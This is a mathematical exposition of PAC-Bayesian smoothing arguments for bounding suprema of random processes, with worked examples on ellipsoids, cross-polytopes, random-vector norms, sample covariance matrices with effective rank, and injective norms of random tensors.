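Hoeffding's lemma does not apply to an unbounded loss, so one must verify the exponential-moment condition in some other way. For a σ²-sub-Gaussian loss, λσ²/(2n) replaces λ/(8n). Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues treat the general case in which a known function ψ bounds ln E[exp(λ(R(θ) − ℓ(θ)))], where ℓ(θ) is the loss on one example.

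This condition concerns only one tail. A non-negative loss can be far above its mean but never more than R(θ) below it, so large losses do not make the exponential moment of R(θ) − ℓ(θ) infinite. A finite second moment is then enough. For x ≥ 0 we have exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2, and applying this to each example gives

E[exp(λ(R(θ) − r(θ)))] ≤ exp(λ²E[ℓ(θ)²]/(2n)).

The PAC-Bayes theorem follows with λE_ρ[E[ℓ(θ)²]]/(2n) in place of λ/(8n). This bounds the risk from above for losses with tails as heavy as those of a Pareto distribution with finite variance, but the bound contains an unknown second moment. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues prove a version under the same assumption that does not require choosing λ in advance. A bound on how far the empirical risk can exceed the true risk does depend on the upper tail, and the exponential method fails there for such losses.

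Wang and Yang study how large the bound is for sub-exponential losses when ρ is the Gibbs posterior. By the equality case, the sum E_ρ[r] + KL(ρ, π)/λ then equals −(1/λ) ln E_π[exp(−λr)], whose size depends on how much prior probability lies near the best predictors. In a regular model with d parameters, the set of θ whose risk is within ε of the minimum has prior probability of order ε^(d/2), which leads to a term of (d/2) ln n. In singular models, where many parameter values describe the same predictor, a smaller exponent called the real log canonical threshold replaces d/2.

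A model with two parameters shows the effect. Let the prior be uniform on the square with −1 ≤ a, b ≤ 1. If the excess risk is a² + b², the region where it is below 0.0001 has prior probability 0.00008. If the predictor depends on a and b only through their product and the excess risk is (ab)², the corresponding region is a cross along the two axes, with probability 0.056. A posterior that equals the prior restricted to a region A has divergence ln(1/π(A)), which is 9.5 for the first, regular model and 2.9 for the second, singular one. Sumio Watanabe's earlier theory of singular models described the limit of large n for a fixed model. Wang and Yang prove bounds for finite samples and apply them to low-rank matrix completion and neural networks, where they find these bounds substantially tighter than bounds based on the size of the whole parameter space.

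## From averages to a supremum by smoothing the index

Smoothing turns the PAC-Bayes theorem, a bound on averages, into a bound on a supremum. We give each index point v a distribution ρ_v spread around v and apply the theorem to all these distributions at once. Then we estimate how much the process at v can differ from its average under ρ_v.

Bahmani (2018), in *Estimation from Nonlinear Observations via Convex Programming with Application to Bilinear Regression*, describes the general method. It approximates the supremum of the process by the supremum of its averages over a family of distributions, such as distributions with mean v. When the process is regular enough, it turns the approximate bound into an exact one.

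### The three steps

We want the supremum of a process G(θ) over an index set T. The smoothing distributions usually put some mass outside T, so G must be defined on a larger set Θ. For a fixed λ > 0, let ψ(θ) = ln E[exp(λG(θ))] and suppose that it is finite. Then Z(θ) = λG(θ) − ψ(θ) satisfies the exponential-moment condition with equality.

The first step is to choose a prior π on Θ and a smoothing distribution ρ_v for each v in T. The second is to apply the PAC-Bayes theorem to Z, which is useful when some number bounds KL(ρ_v, π) for every v. The third is to add the smoothing error, G(v) − E_{ρ_v}[G]. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all v in T simultaneously,

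G(v) ≤ (1/λ) E_{ρ_v}[ψ] + (KL(ρ_v, π) + ln(1/δ))/λ + (G(v) − E_{ρ_v}[G]).

A bound that holds for all v on a single event is a bound on the supremum. In many applications the divergence is the same for every v, so the analyst knows the best λ before the data arrive and does not need a grid.

The bound on the expected supremum has no ln(1/δ) term. Let W be the average of exp(Z) under the prior, as in the proof of the theorem. The change-of-measure inequality gives λE_{ρ_v}[G] − E_{ρ_v}[ψ] − KL(ρ_v, π) ≤ ln W for all v, and E[ln W] ≤ ln E[W] = 0 by Jensen's inequality. So if E_{ρ_v}[ψ] + KL(ρ_v, π) ≤ c for every v, the expected supremum of the averages is at most c/λ.

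Oliveira (2013), in *The lower tail of random quadratic forms*, combines the first two steps into one proposition for Gaussian smoothing. Let C be an invertible covariance matrix and suppose that E[exp(Z(θ))] ≤ 1 for every θ in d-dimensional space. Then for any t ≥ 0, with probability at least 1 − exp(−t),

E_{N(v,C)}[Z] ≤ t + ½ v′C⁻¹v for all v simultaneously.

The proof takes N(0, C) as the prior, and the last term is its divergence from N(v, C). Oliveira also assumes that Z(θ) is continuous in θ and that its Gaussian average is continuous in v, so that the supremum over uncountably many v is a random variable. He took the idea of Gaussian smoothing from Jean-Yves Audibert and Olivier Catoni, who credit John Langford and John Shawe-Taylor's work on classifiers.

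The proposition requires the exponential-moment condition at every θ, including points far from the set of interest. Gaussian noise moves a unit vector off the sphere and, with small probability, moves it a long way.

### How large the smoothing error is

For a linear process G(v) = x′v, where x is a random vector, the smoothing error is zero whenever ρ_v has mean v, because averaging x′θ over θ drawn from ρ_v then gives x′v. Every norm of a random vector is the supremum of such a process.

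For a quadratic form G(v) = v′Av with Gaussian smoothing N(v, γI), write θ = v + √γ g with g a standard Gaussian vector. Then

θ′Aθ = v′Av + 2√γ v′Ag + γ g′Ag.

The middle term has mean zero, and g′Ag has mean tr(A), the sum of the diagonal entries of A. The average under ρ_v therefore exceeds v′Av by γ tr(A) for every v.

The smoothing error can be tiny even when the noise is large. Let A be the error of the sample covariance matrix for n = 10,000 standard Gaussian vectors in d = 100 dimensions, and take γ = 1/d, as Oliveira does. The noise is then typically about as long as v itself, and the divergence is only 50. The smoothing error has size tr(A)/d, the mean eigenvalue of A. The positive and negative eigenvalues nearly cancel in the trace, so this mean has a standard deviation of about 0.0014, while the largest eigenvalue is about 0.21.

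One can also remove the error entirely. The largest absolute eigenvalue of A is the supremum of u′Av over pairs of unit vectors u and v. Zhivotovskiy (2022), in *Dimension-free Bounds for Sums of Independent Matrices and Simple Tensors*, draws θ with mean u and, independently, ν with mean v. The average of θ′Aν is then exactly u′Av, but the bound gains a second divergence term.

Suppose G satisfies only a Lipschitz condition, |G(v) − G(w)| ≤ L‖v − w‖. Smoothing with N(v, σ²I) moves the argument by σ‖g‖, and E‖g‖ ≤ √d, so the smoothed value differs from G(v) by at most Lσ√d. The first-order Taylor term averages to zero, so if the second derivatives of G are at most M in every direction, the error is at most Mσ²d/2, which is a better bound for small σ. In learning problems, going from the smoothed value back to G(v) means going from a Gibbs predictor back to the single predictor at the posterior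 mean. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) isolates this step as an exact penalty term added to the bound on the Gibbs risk.

The factor √d is often too pessimistic. Bahmani needs a lower bound, uniform over directions h, on the sample average of q(h) = ½|x′h|, where x is a random vector built from the gradients of the observation functions. By the triangle inequality, q(h) and q(h + σg) differ by at most q(σg), whose mean is at most σΓ with Γ² = ¼E‖x‖². So Γ replaces L√d and can be far smaller if the data lie close to a low-dimensional subspace.

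The sample average of the smoothing error must also be small. Since q(σg) does not involve h, Bahmani can truncate q and then cover all directions with one use of Hoeffding's inequality. He chooses σ = εm/(4Γ), where m is the smallest mean of q over the directions of interest and ε is the desired relative accuracy. With this choice, the two places where smoothing enters contribute εm/2 in total, and the divergence is 8Γ²/(ε²m²). The required sample size depends on Γ² instead of the dimension.

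### Less noise, more divergence

For Gaussian smoothing of unit vectors, the KL divergence is 1/(2σ²), so halving σ quadruples it. For example, a process in 100 dimensions might have Lipschitz constant 1 and be sub-Gaussian at every θ with variance proxy 0.0001, like an average of 10,000 independent variables with variance proxy 1. With δ = 0.05 and the best λ for each σ, the bound on its supremum over the unit sphere is 0.01 × √(2(KL + ln 20)) plus the smoothing error.

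| σ | KL(ρ_v, π) | Deviation term | Smoothing error, at most | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 1.100 |
| 0.0316 | 500 | 0.317 | 0.316 | 0.633 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.103 | 1.000 | 1.103 |

The best σ makes the two terms nearly equal, and the total is then about 2√(0.01 × √d). The 0.01 is 1/√n, so this bound shrinks only like n^(−1/4), much more slowly than the usual n^(−1/2). The rate is slow because the Lipschitz estimate bounds the smoothing error by a worst case that does not improve with more data. If G is a centred average, its differences are also centred averages and shrink as n grows. Smoothing at many scales, as in chaining, makes use of this shrinkage.

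The noise raises the first term of the bound even when the smoothing error is zero. For x′θ with x standard Gaussian, ψ(θ) = λ²‖θ‖²/2, and the average of ‖θ‖² under N(v, σ²I) is ‖v‖² + σ²d.

The conflict is sharper when the exponential moment is finite only for θ near zero, as happens for quadratic forms in Gaussian data. *Finite sample behavior of the maximum likelihood estimator in the Poisson model* (2026) explains that the posteriors must put most of their mass near the origin to control ψ, yet spread enough to keep the divergence from blowing up. Gaussian noise always gives some weight to points where ψ is infinite, so Zhivotovskiy restricts N(v, Σ/β) to the ball of radius r = √(2 tr(Σ)/β) around v. By Markov's inequality the ball holds at least half of the mass, so the restriction adds at most ln 2 to the divergence, and by symmetry the mean stays at v.

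### Point masses, balls and nets

On a finite index set with a uniform prior, taking each ρ_v to be a point mass at v gives no smoothing error and recovers the union bound. Spreading ρ_v over several elements can improve on it. In the earlier example of 1,000 standard Gaussian variables that are all copies of one variable, the union bound gave a 95% threshold of 4.45. Taking ρ_v = π for every v makes the divergence zero, and the smoothing error stays zero because the variables are equal. The threshold falls to 2.45, the value for a single variable. With ten groups of 100 copies, ρ_v can be uniform on the group containing v, which gives a divergence of ln 10 and a threshold of 3.26. Alquier quotes the title of a tutorial by Tim van Erven that calls PAC-Bayes "a continuous union bound", but adds that Catoni sees more in the method than that.

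The classical way to pass from a finite set to a continuum is an ε-net, a finite set of points such that every index lies within distance ε of one of them. One applies the union bound on the net and then controls the difference between each index and its nearest net point. Zhivotovskiy describes his own approach as a smoothed version of this argument. Let π be uniform on the ball of radius 1 + ε around the origin and, for each unit vector v, let ρ_v be uniform on the ball of radius ε around v. The small ball lies inside the large one, and the ratio of the two densities on it is the ratio of the volumes, so

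KL(ρ_v, π) = d ln((1 + ε)/ε).

For comparison, a standard volume argument gives an ε-net of the sphere with at most (1 + 2/ε)^d points, so the logarithm of its size is at most d ln(1 + 2/ε). For fixed ε, this bound and the KL divergence from smoothing are both proportional to d. At ε = 1/2, they are about 1.61d and 1.10d respectively.

The length of a standard Gaussian vector x, which is the supremum of x′v over the unit sphere, shows how much the choice matters. With a net, each x′v differs from its value at the nearest net point by at most ε‖x‖, so ‖x‖ is at most the maximum over the net divided by 1 − ε. The expected length is therefore at most √(2d ln(1 + 2/ε))/(1 − ε), and the best ε, about 0.15, gives 2.7√d. Uniform distributions on balls avoid the division by 1 − ε because the mean of ρ_v is v. The average of ‖θ‖² under ρ_v is at most 1 + ε², so the bound is √(2(1 + ε²) d ln(1 + 1/ε)),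 or about 1.6√d at ε = 0.7. Gaussian smoothing gives √(d + 1/σ²), which approaches √d as σ grows. The true expected length is just below √d.

The net argument sometimes fails altogether. Oliveira wants a lower bound on v′Σ̂v for all v, where Σ̂ is the sample covariance matrix, assuming only a condition on fourth moments. Moving from a net to the whole sphere would require upper bounds on the same quadratic form, which don't follow from his assumption. Gaussian smoothing only requires control of the trace of Σ̂, which he gets by truncating the data.

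### An ellipsoid

Let Σ be a covariance matrix and let the index set be the ellipsoid of points v = Σ^{1/2}u with ‖u‖ = 1. The lengths of its semi-axes are the square roots of the eigenvalues of Σ. We want to bound the expected supremum of x′v over this set, where x is a standard Gaussian vector.

Zhivotovskiy gives the noise the shape of the ellipsoid. The prior is N(0, Σ/β) and the smoothing distribution is ρ_v = N(v, Σ/β), for some β > 0. The divergence is

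KL(ρ_v, π) = ½ v′(βΣ⁻¹)v = (β/2) u′u = β/2,

the same for long and short axes. The average of ‖θ‖² under ρ_v is ‖v‖² + tr(Σ)/β, which is at most ‖Σ‖ + tr(Σ)/β, where ‖Σ‖ is the largest eigenvalue. Since the smoothing error is zero, the expected supremum is at most

(λ/2)(‖Σ‖ + tr(Σ)/β) + β/(2λ).

The best λ turns this into √(β‖Σ‖ + tr(Σ)), and letting β go to zero gives

E[sup_v x′v] ≤ √tr(Σ).

As β goes to zero, the noise becomes infinitely wide and the divergence goes to zero. The best λ also goes to zero, so the term ln(1/δ)/λ grows without limit. A high-probability bound therefore requires a positive β.

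Suppose the eigenvalues are 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, 1/d. The trace is close to ln d + 0.58, so the bound grows like √(ln d). For d = 10,000 it is √9.79 ≈ 3.13, and the true expected supremum is about 3.12. This bound depends on the shape of the noise. With round noise N(v, σ²I), the same calculation gives √(d + 1/σ²) again, which is never below 100 for d = 10,000.

A standard alternative is Richard Dudley's theorem, which bounds the expected supremum by a constant times the entropy integral. This is the integral of √(ln N(ε)) over all ε, where N(ε) is the smallest number of balls of radius ε that cover the index set. The projection of the ellipsoid onto its k longest axes contains a k-dimensional ball of radius 1/√k, and comparing volumes shows that covering this ball with balls of half its radius takes at least 2ᵏ of them. So √(ln N(ε)) is at least about 0.83√k at ε = 1/(2√k), or roughly 0.42/ε.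 Integrating from 1/(2√d) to 1/2 gives about 0.2 ln d. Dudley's integral therefore grows at least as fast as ln d (and in fact no faster), while the expected supremum itself grows like √(ln d).

Dudley's integral can be infinite even when the expected supremum is finite. With eigenvalues 1/(i ln² i) for i = 2, 3, …, the trace converges to about 2.11, so the expected supremum is at most 1.45 in any dimension, but Dudley's integral diverges by the covering argument above. *Chaining, Interpolation, and Convexity* (2015) uses semi-axes of this kind and calls ellipsoids the classical example of the failure of Dudley's bound. *The power of random information for numerical approximation and integration* (2022) notes that in m dimensions the bound is too large by at most a factor of order ln m. *Simple and Sharp Generalization Bounds via Lifting* (Liu, 2025) notes that the integral is sharp, up to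 a constant factor, when the process is stationary, meaning that distance-preserving symmetries can carry any index point to any other. The sphere has such symmetries, but an ellipsoid with unequal axes does not.

The ellipsoid bound does not need PAC-Bayes. Since x′Σ^{1/2}u = (Σ^{1/2}x)′u, the supremum is the length of Σ^{1/2}x by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the mean of this length is at most √(E‖Σ^{1/2}x‖²) = √tr(Σ). Zhivotovskiy notes this and adds that his proof, which also uses the mean square of a Gaussian vector, is closer to this algebraic argument than to the geometric argument of chaining. The advantage of his proof is that the same prior also works for sample covariance matrices.

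### A cross-polytope

Gaussian noise works well for ellipsoids. The cross-polytope is the set of v with |v₁| + … + |v_d| ≤ 1, and its corners are the 2d points ±e_i, where e_i is the unit vector along the i-th axis. A linear function reaches its maximum over the set at a corner, so the supremum of x′v is the largest |x_i|. For d = 10,000, the expected supremum is about 4.0.

Smoothing with N(v, σ²I) gives √(d + 1/σ²) once more, hence at best 100. The bound depends on the set only through the largest length of a vector in it, which is 1, so it is the same as for the whole unit ball. Changing the covariance matrix does not help either. With prior N(0, C) and ρ_v = N(v, C), average the bound over the d points v = e_i. The result is

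(λ/2)(1 + tr(C)) + tr(C⁻¹)/(2dλ),

which is at least √(tr(C) tr(C⁻¹)/d) for every λ. The product of the two traces is never below d², so the bound is never below √d = 100.

Now put the prior on the corners, with probability 1/(2d) each. Any v in the cross-polytope is an average of corners. Give the corner e_i or −e_i, according to the sign of v_i, the weight |v_i|, and divide whatever weight is left equally between e₁ and −e₁, where it cancels. The resulting distribution ρ_v has mean v, so the smoothing error is zero. Its divergence from the uniform prior is ln(2d) at a corner and smaller elsewhere. Every corner has length 1, so ψ = λ²/2 there, and the expected supremum is at most

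λ/2 + ln(2d)/λ = √(2 ln(2d)) ≈ 4.45

for the best λ. This is the union bound over the corners, extended to the whole set at no cost. The same reasoning works for any polytope with N corners of length at most r and gives r√(2 ln N). It would be a poor choice for a sphere, since a polytope close to a sphere needs a number of corners exponential in d. Dudley's integral is inaccurate for the cross-polytope as well, according to *Gaussian Width of Convex Sets via Integral Decompositions* (2026).

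The uniform prior is right here because all corners are alike. Suppose instead that the coordinates x_i are Gaussian with standard deviations σ_i = 1/√ln(i + 1), which fall slowly, and that we want a 95% bound on the largest |x_i|. A uniform prior on the 2d signed coordinates gives σ_i√(2(ln(2d) + ln 20)) for coordinate i. At i = 1 and d = 10,000 this is 6.1, and it grows with d. Give each of ±e_i prior weight 1/(2(i + 1)²) instead, which adds up to less than 1, so the remainder can go anywhere. If we also let λ depend on i in a way fixed in advance, the bound for coordinate i becomes

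σ_i √(2(ln 2 + 2 ln(i + 1) + ln 20)).

This is largest at i = 1, where it is 3.83 for every d. The later coordinates have small prior weight and therefore a large divergence, but their small variance offsets this.

Bahmani (2026), in *Variational Tail Bounds for Norms of Random Vectors and Matrices*, gets bounds of the same order for both cases by a related method that has no KL term. He draws a random direction U from one fixed distribution and compares a norm ‖x‖ with |U′x|. The reciprocal of the smallest probability, over all x, that |U′x| ≥ ‖x‖ replaces the divergence. With U uniform on suitably scaled corners, this reciprocal is at most 2d, and the bound on the largest |x_i| is √(2e(ln(2d) + t)) with probability at least 1 − exp(−t). For unequal variances he bounds the expected maximum by 2 maxᵢ σ_i√ln(i + 1) + √2 σ₁, with the σ_i in decreasing order. His method needs only finite moments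 of U′x, whereas a PAC-Bayesian bound needs finite exponential moments. He also notes that the standard method can be difficult in practice because the user has to find a prior and a family of posteriors whose divergence is small and easy to calculate.

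## Norms of random vectors and matrices

The length of a vector x is the largest value of x′v over unit vectors v, and the operator norm ‖A‖ of a matrix A is the largest value of u′Av over pairs of unit vectors u and v. Both x′v and u′Av are linear in each index vector, so smoothing introduces no error, and only the exponential moments and the divergence need bounds.

### The length of a random vector

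Let X be a random vector with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, and suppose that

ln E[exp(λX′θ)] ≤ λ²θ′Σθ/2 for all θ and λ.

Gaussian vectors satisfy this with equality. Take the prior N(0, I/β) and, for each unit vector v, the smoothing distribution N(v, I/β). The divergence is β/2, and the average of θ′Σθ is v′Σv + tr(Σ)/β, which is at most ‖Σ‖ + tr(Σ)/β. By the PAC-Bayes theorem, with probability at least 1 − exp(−t), all unit vectors v satisfy

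X′v ≤ (λ/2)(‖Σ‖ + tr(Σ)/β) + (β/2 + t)/λ.

The left-hand side has supremum ‖X‖. The best λ turns the right-hand side into the square root of (‖Σ‖ + tr(Σ)/β)(β + 2t), and the best β is √(2t tr(Σ)/‖Σ‖). Neither depends on the data, and the result is

‖X‖² ≤ tr(Σ) + 2√(2t tr(Σ)‖Σ‖) + 2t‖Σ‖.

The right-hand side is a perfect square, so ‖X‖ ≤ √tr(Σ) + √(2t‖Σ‖). The classical Gaussian concentration inequality gives the same result for Gaussian vectors, but the proof here needs only the bound on exponential moments. For a standard Gaussian vector in 100 dimensions and t = ln 20, the bound is 12.4, and the exact 95th percentile of the norm is 11.2.

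Isotropic noise worked badly for the ellipsoid but is suitable here because the two calculations use different coordinates. If X = Σ^{1/2}x with x standard Gaussian, then X′v = x′(Σ^{1/2}v), so noise around v with covariance I/β becomes noise around Σ^{1/2}v with covariance Σ/β.

Several recent papers build on the PAC-Bayesian technique. One of them, *A variational approach to dimension-free self-normalized concentration* (2025), names Catoni as the first to use it outside learning theory, followed by Oliveira for quadratic forms and by Catoni and Ilaria Giulini for the norms of random vectors.

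For heavier tails we need a measure of tail size. The ψ₁ norm of a random variable Y is the smallest K > 0 with E[exp(|Y|/K)] ≤ 2, and the ψ₂ norm is the smallest K > 0 with E[exp(Y²/K²)] ≤ 2. A variable is sub-exponential if its ψ₁ norm is finite, and sub-Gaussian (after centring) if its ψ₂ norm is finite. A standard Gaussian variable has ψ₂ norm √(8/3).

Suppose that every projection v′X has ψ₁ norm at most κ√(v′Σv). The exponential moment is then finite only for small λ, so Zhivotovskiy uses truncated Gaussian smoothing distributions, with β = 2t. For t ≥ 1, with probability at least 1 − exp(−t), he gets

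‖X‖ ≤ 8κ(√(t tr(Σ)) + t√‖Σ‖).

The trace now carries a factor t, which cannot be removed in general. Let X = √d ZU, where Z is a standard Gaussian number and U is an independent random point on the unit sphere. Then X has identity covariance and sub-exponential projections, but its length √d|Z| exceeds √(2td) with probability roughly exp(−t).

### Effective rank and the sample covariance matrix

The effective rank of a covariance matrix Σ is

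r = tr(Σ)/‖Σ‖.

The effective rank of Σ is its trace divided by its largest eigenvalue. It lies between 1 and the ordinary rank of Σ, and it equals the dimension d when Σ is the identity. If the eigenvalues are 1/i² for i = 1, …, 10,000, the ordinary rank is 10,000 but the effective rank is about 1.64, since the trace is close to π²/6 and the largest eigenvalue is 1.

Zhivotovskiy proves a bound on the error of an estimated covariance matrix in which r takes the place of d. Let M₁, …, Mₙ be independent copies of a random positive semidefinite matrix M with mean Σ, and suppose that for some κ ≥ 1 the ψ₁ norm of x′Mx is at most κ²x′Σx for every vector x. If n ≥ 4r + t, then with probability at least 1 − exp(−t)

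‖(1/n) Σᵢ Mᵢ − Σ‖ ≤ 20κ²‖Σ‖ √((4r + t)/n).

The main case is M = XX′, where X has mean zero and the ψ₂ norm of each projection v′X is at most κ√(v′Σv). The average of the matrices XᵢXᵢ′ is then the sample covariance matrix.

For Gaussian data, κ² = 8/3, so 20κ² is about 53. In 10,000 dimensions, with a million samples and t = ln 20, the bound is 0.165 if the covariance matrix has eigenvalues 1/i² and 10.7 if it is the identity. The constants are far from sharp, and Zhivotovskiy made little attempt to optimise them. For the identity, the largest eigenvalue of the error is about (1 + √(d/n))² − 1 = 0.21. For the eigenvalues 1/i², the error along the first axis alone has a standard deviation of √(2/n) = 0.0014. The rate is right, however, because Vladimir Koltchinskii and Karim Lounici proved a lower bound of order ‖Σ‖√(r/n) for Gaussian data.

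### Proof of the covariance bound

We can assume Σ is invertible, since otherwise the data lie in a subspace and we can work there. For unit vectors a and b, let u = Σ^{1/2}a and v = Σ^{1/2}b. Then a′Mb = u′Σ^{-1/2}MΣ^{-1/2}v, so the index set consists of pairs (u, v) of points on an ellipsoid.

Under the prior, θ and ν are independent with distribution N(0, Σ/β). Under the smoothing distribution for (u, v), θ has distribution N(u, Σ/β) and ν has distribution N(v, Σ/β), each restricted to the ball of radius √(2 tr(Σ)/β) around its mean. Each vector contributes β/2 to the divergence, as for the ellipsoid, plus at most ln 2 for the truncation, so the total is at most 2 ln 2 + β.

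We set β = 2r. The radius of the ball is then √‖Σ‖, the length of the ellipsoid's longest semi-axis, so θ and ν have length at most 2√‖Σ‖. The divergence is at most 2 ln 2 + 2r, which is below 4r because r ≥ 1. A much smaller β would make the noise long and the exponential moments large, and a much larger β would increase the divergence. Any fixed multiple of r gives the same rate.

It remains to bound the exponential moments. For a positive semidefinite matrix B, |θ′Bν| ≤ ½(θ′Bθ + ν′Bν). With B = Σ^{-1/2}MΣ^{-1/2}, this inequality bounds the ψ₁ norm of θ′Bν by ½κ²(‖θ‖² + ‖ν‖²). Subtracting the mean at most doubles the norm, so the centred variable has ψ₁ norm at most K = 8κ²‖Σ‖ for every θ and ν that the smoothing distributions can produce.

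If Y has mean zero and ψ₁ norm at most K, and if |λ|K ≤ 1, then expanding the exponential gives

E[exp(λY)] ≤ 1 + Σ_{p≥2} (|λ|K)ᵖ E[(|Y|/K)ᵖ]/p! ≤ 1 + λ²K² ≤ exp(λ²K²).

The middle step uses E[exp(|Y|/K)] − 1 ≤ 1 and, for p ≥ 2, (|λ|K)ᵖ ≤ λ²K². The prior also gives weight to longer vectors, for which the moment may be infinite, so we set the process to zero there. The exponential-moment condition then holds, and the smoothing distributions give no weight to those vectors.

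The PAC-Bayes theorem now gives, for all unit vectors a and b at once,

a′((1/n) Σᵢ Mᵢ − Σ)b ≤ 64λκ⁴‖Σ‖² + (4r + t)/(λn).

With λ = √((4r + t)/n)/(16κ²‖Σ‖), the two terms contribute 4 and 16 to the constant 20. The condition n ≥ 4r + t keeps λK below 1. Doubling λ would make the terms equal and lower the constant to 16. Zhivotovskiy's printed proof uses exp(4λ²K²) in place of the sharper exp(λ²K²). For the same λ, this would give 32 instead of 20, so the constant he states requires the sharper estimate.

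The construction also works for other matrices. *Finite sample behavior of the maximum likelihood estimator in the Poisson model* uses differently shaped noise for the left and right vectors of a bilinear form, and sets each β to the effective rank of the corresponding covariance matrix. *Dimension-free Bounds for Covariance Estimation with Tensor-Train Structure* (2025) applies the PAC-Bayes inequality to the norm of a covariance error whose entries have been rearranged into another matrix.

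### Earlier proofs

Koltchinskii and Lounici proved the bound for sample covariance matrices in 2017, with data in a general Hilbert space. They used generic chaining for quadratic processes and Talagrand's majorising measure theorem, which make explicit constants hard to extract. Another proof uses a matrix deviation inequality of Liaw, Mehrabian, Plan and Vershynin, but it gives κ⁴ in place of κ², or κ² ln κ with a later improvement. The weaker dependence on κ matters for data with occasional large values, where κ is large.

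Ramon van Handel avoided majorising measures by comparing the quadratic process with a simpler Gaussian one. His result bounds the expected error and holds only for Gaussian data. A separate concentration inequality turns it into a high-probability bound. General matrix concentration inequalities apply more widely, but they add logarithmic factors and give weaker tails in this problem.

Earlier PAC-Bayesian proofs needed more samples than Zhivotovskiy's. Catoni's 2016 bound reaches the rate √(d/n) only for n ≥ d⁵, because he controlled the exponential moment of the quadratic form through the length of the longest sample. Giulini's dimension-free version also needs n to exceed a power of r. Zhivotovskiy removed this requirement by truncating the smoothing distribution instead of bounding the samples.

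### Where the covariance bound is loose or fails

The assumption on M restricts each direction separately, so the bound does not improve when the directions are strongly dependent. Zhivotovskiy gives the example M = |g|I, where g is a standard Gaussian variable. The diagonal entries are all the same random variable, so the error is that of one sample average, of order √(t/n). But the effective rank is d, so the theorem gives √((d + t)/n). The union bound was loose for the same reason with 1,000 copies of one Gaussian variable.

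Tails heavier than sub-Gaussian cause a different difficulty. A distribution P is log-concave if P(tA + (1 − t)B) ≥ P(A)ᵗP(B)^{1−t} for all sets A and B and all t between 0 and 1. Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on convex bodies are examples. Projections of a log-concave vector are sub-exponential, so their squares can have tails like exp(−√s), in which case every positive exponential moment of the square is infinite.

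Zhivotovskiy splits the squares (v′Xᵢ)² at a level of order ‖Σ‖√(n/r). The function ψ(x) equals x between −1 and 1, −1 below that range and 1 above it, and it satisfies e^ψ(x) ≤ 1 + x + x². Bounding the exponential moment of ψ(x) therefore requires only the first two moments of x, and hence only four moments of v′X when x = λ(v′X)². With a suitable scale λ, the PAC-Bayes theorem shows that the capped averages (1/(nλ)) Σᵢ ψ(λ(v′Xᵢ)²) are within a constant times ‖Σ‖√((r + t)/n) of E[(v′X)²] for all unit v.

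Capping discards the parts of the squares above the threshold. Zhivotovskiy bounds these parts using a decoupling-chaining argument of Radosław Adamczak, Alexander Litvak, Alain Pajor and Nicole Tomczak-Jaegermann. The argument bounds the sum of any k of the squares, for all directions and all k at once, in terms of k and the length of the longest sample. Grigoris Paouris's inequality for log-concave vectors then bounds that length. When n is at least a constant times r, the final error is at most a constant times ‖Σ‖√(r/n), except with probability at most c exp(−(rn)^{1/4}) + 2 exp(−r).

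PAC-Bayes handles only the capped part of this proof. That part is enough to bound how far the variance is underestimated, because capping can only lower the squares. Such lower bounds also hold for heavy-tailed least squares under a fourth-moment assumption.

### Random tensors

A tensor of order k is an array with k indices, and it defines a function T(x₁, …, x_k) that is linear in each of its k vector arguments. The tensor's injective norm is the largest value of this function over unit vectors. For k = 2 this is the operator norm.

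The sample covariance matrix is an average of products XᵢXᵢ′. Averages of s-fold products of Xᵢ with itself are their higher-order version, and the error has norm

sup_v |(1/n) Σᵢ (v′Xᵢ)ˢ − E[(v′X)ˢ]|.

For sub-Gaussian or log-concave vectors with covariance Σ of effective rank r, Zhivotovskiy bounds the largest deviation, over unit vectors v, of the empirical s-th moment of ⟨X, v⟩ from its expectation. When n ≥ c_s r^{s−1}, the bound is a constant times ‖Σ‖^{s/2}√(r/n). The failure probability is at most cn exp(−√r), so the theorem is informative only when r exceeds roughly (ln n)². Earlier results gave accuracy ε for n of order d^{s/2}ε⁻², up to logarithms. Setting ε = √(d/n) reduces that condition to d^{s/2−1} ≲ 1, which fails in high dimensions for s > 2, so those results do not give this accuracy.

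*Sharp Concentration of Simple Random Tensors* (2025) later gave bounds in terms of the effective rank without unnecessary logarithms. Its expectation bound is sharp for Gaussian data. *Sharp Concentration of Simple Random Tensors II* (2025) extends these results to products of different random vectors. For two vectors, the bounded quantity is the error of an estimated cross-covariance matrix.

A second class of random tensors has the form T = Σⱼ ξⱼTⱼ, where the Tⱼ are fixed tensors of order k and the ξⱼ are independent sub-Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance proxy 1. The entries of T can be strongly dependent. *On the Injective Norm of Sums of Random Tensors* (Aden-Ali, 2025) bounds the expected norm with one application of the PAC-Bayes inequality. The prior for each of the k vectors is N(0, I/β), and the smoothing distribution for (x₁, …, x_k) draws the vectors independently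 from N(xᵢ, I/β). Smoothing introduces no error because T is linear in each vector. The divergence between the two distributions is kβ/2.

For fixed θ = (θ₁, …, θ_k), the logarithm of the exponential moment is at most (λ²/2) Σⱼ Tⱼ(θ₁, …, θ_k)². Averaging over the noise expands this into terms according to how many of the k vectors contribute noise. Let σ_ℓ² be the largest total for ℓ noisy vectors: insert unit vectors xᵢ into the other k − ℓ positions of every Tⱼ, add up the squares of all remaining entries, sum over the possible choices of positions, and maximise over the xᵢ. The best λ then gives

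E‖T‖ ≤ √( k(βσ₀² + σ₁² + σ₂²/β + … + σ_k²/β^{k−1}) ).

For a d × d matrix T of independent standard Gaussian entries, σ₀² = 1, σ₁² = 2d and σ₂² = d². Taking β = d gives E‖T‖ ≤ √(8d), which is about 2.8√d. The true value is close to 2√d.

The bound is much worse for a diagonal matrix with independent standard Gaussian entries on the diagonal. Then σ₀² = 1, σ₁² = 2 and σ₂² = d. For d = 10,000, the best β is 100 and the bound is 20.1, but the norm, which is the largest absolute entry, averages about 4.0. The non-commutative Khintchine inequality, a standard bound on sums of fixed matrices with random coefficients, gives the right order, √(ln d). Aden-Ali describes his proof as "volumetric" and says it does not use matrix structure. He adds that a very different PAC-Bayesian argument, in joint work that was then forthcoming, recovers the Khintchine bound.

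The matrix tools are mostly unavailable for higher-order tensors. Afonso Bandeira, Sivakanth Gopi, Haotian Jiang, Kevin Lucca and Thomas Rothvoss proved the previous bound for this model using Dudley's entropy integral and estimates of covering numbers. Its leading term had an extra factor of ln d, which Aden-Ali removes.

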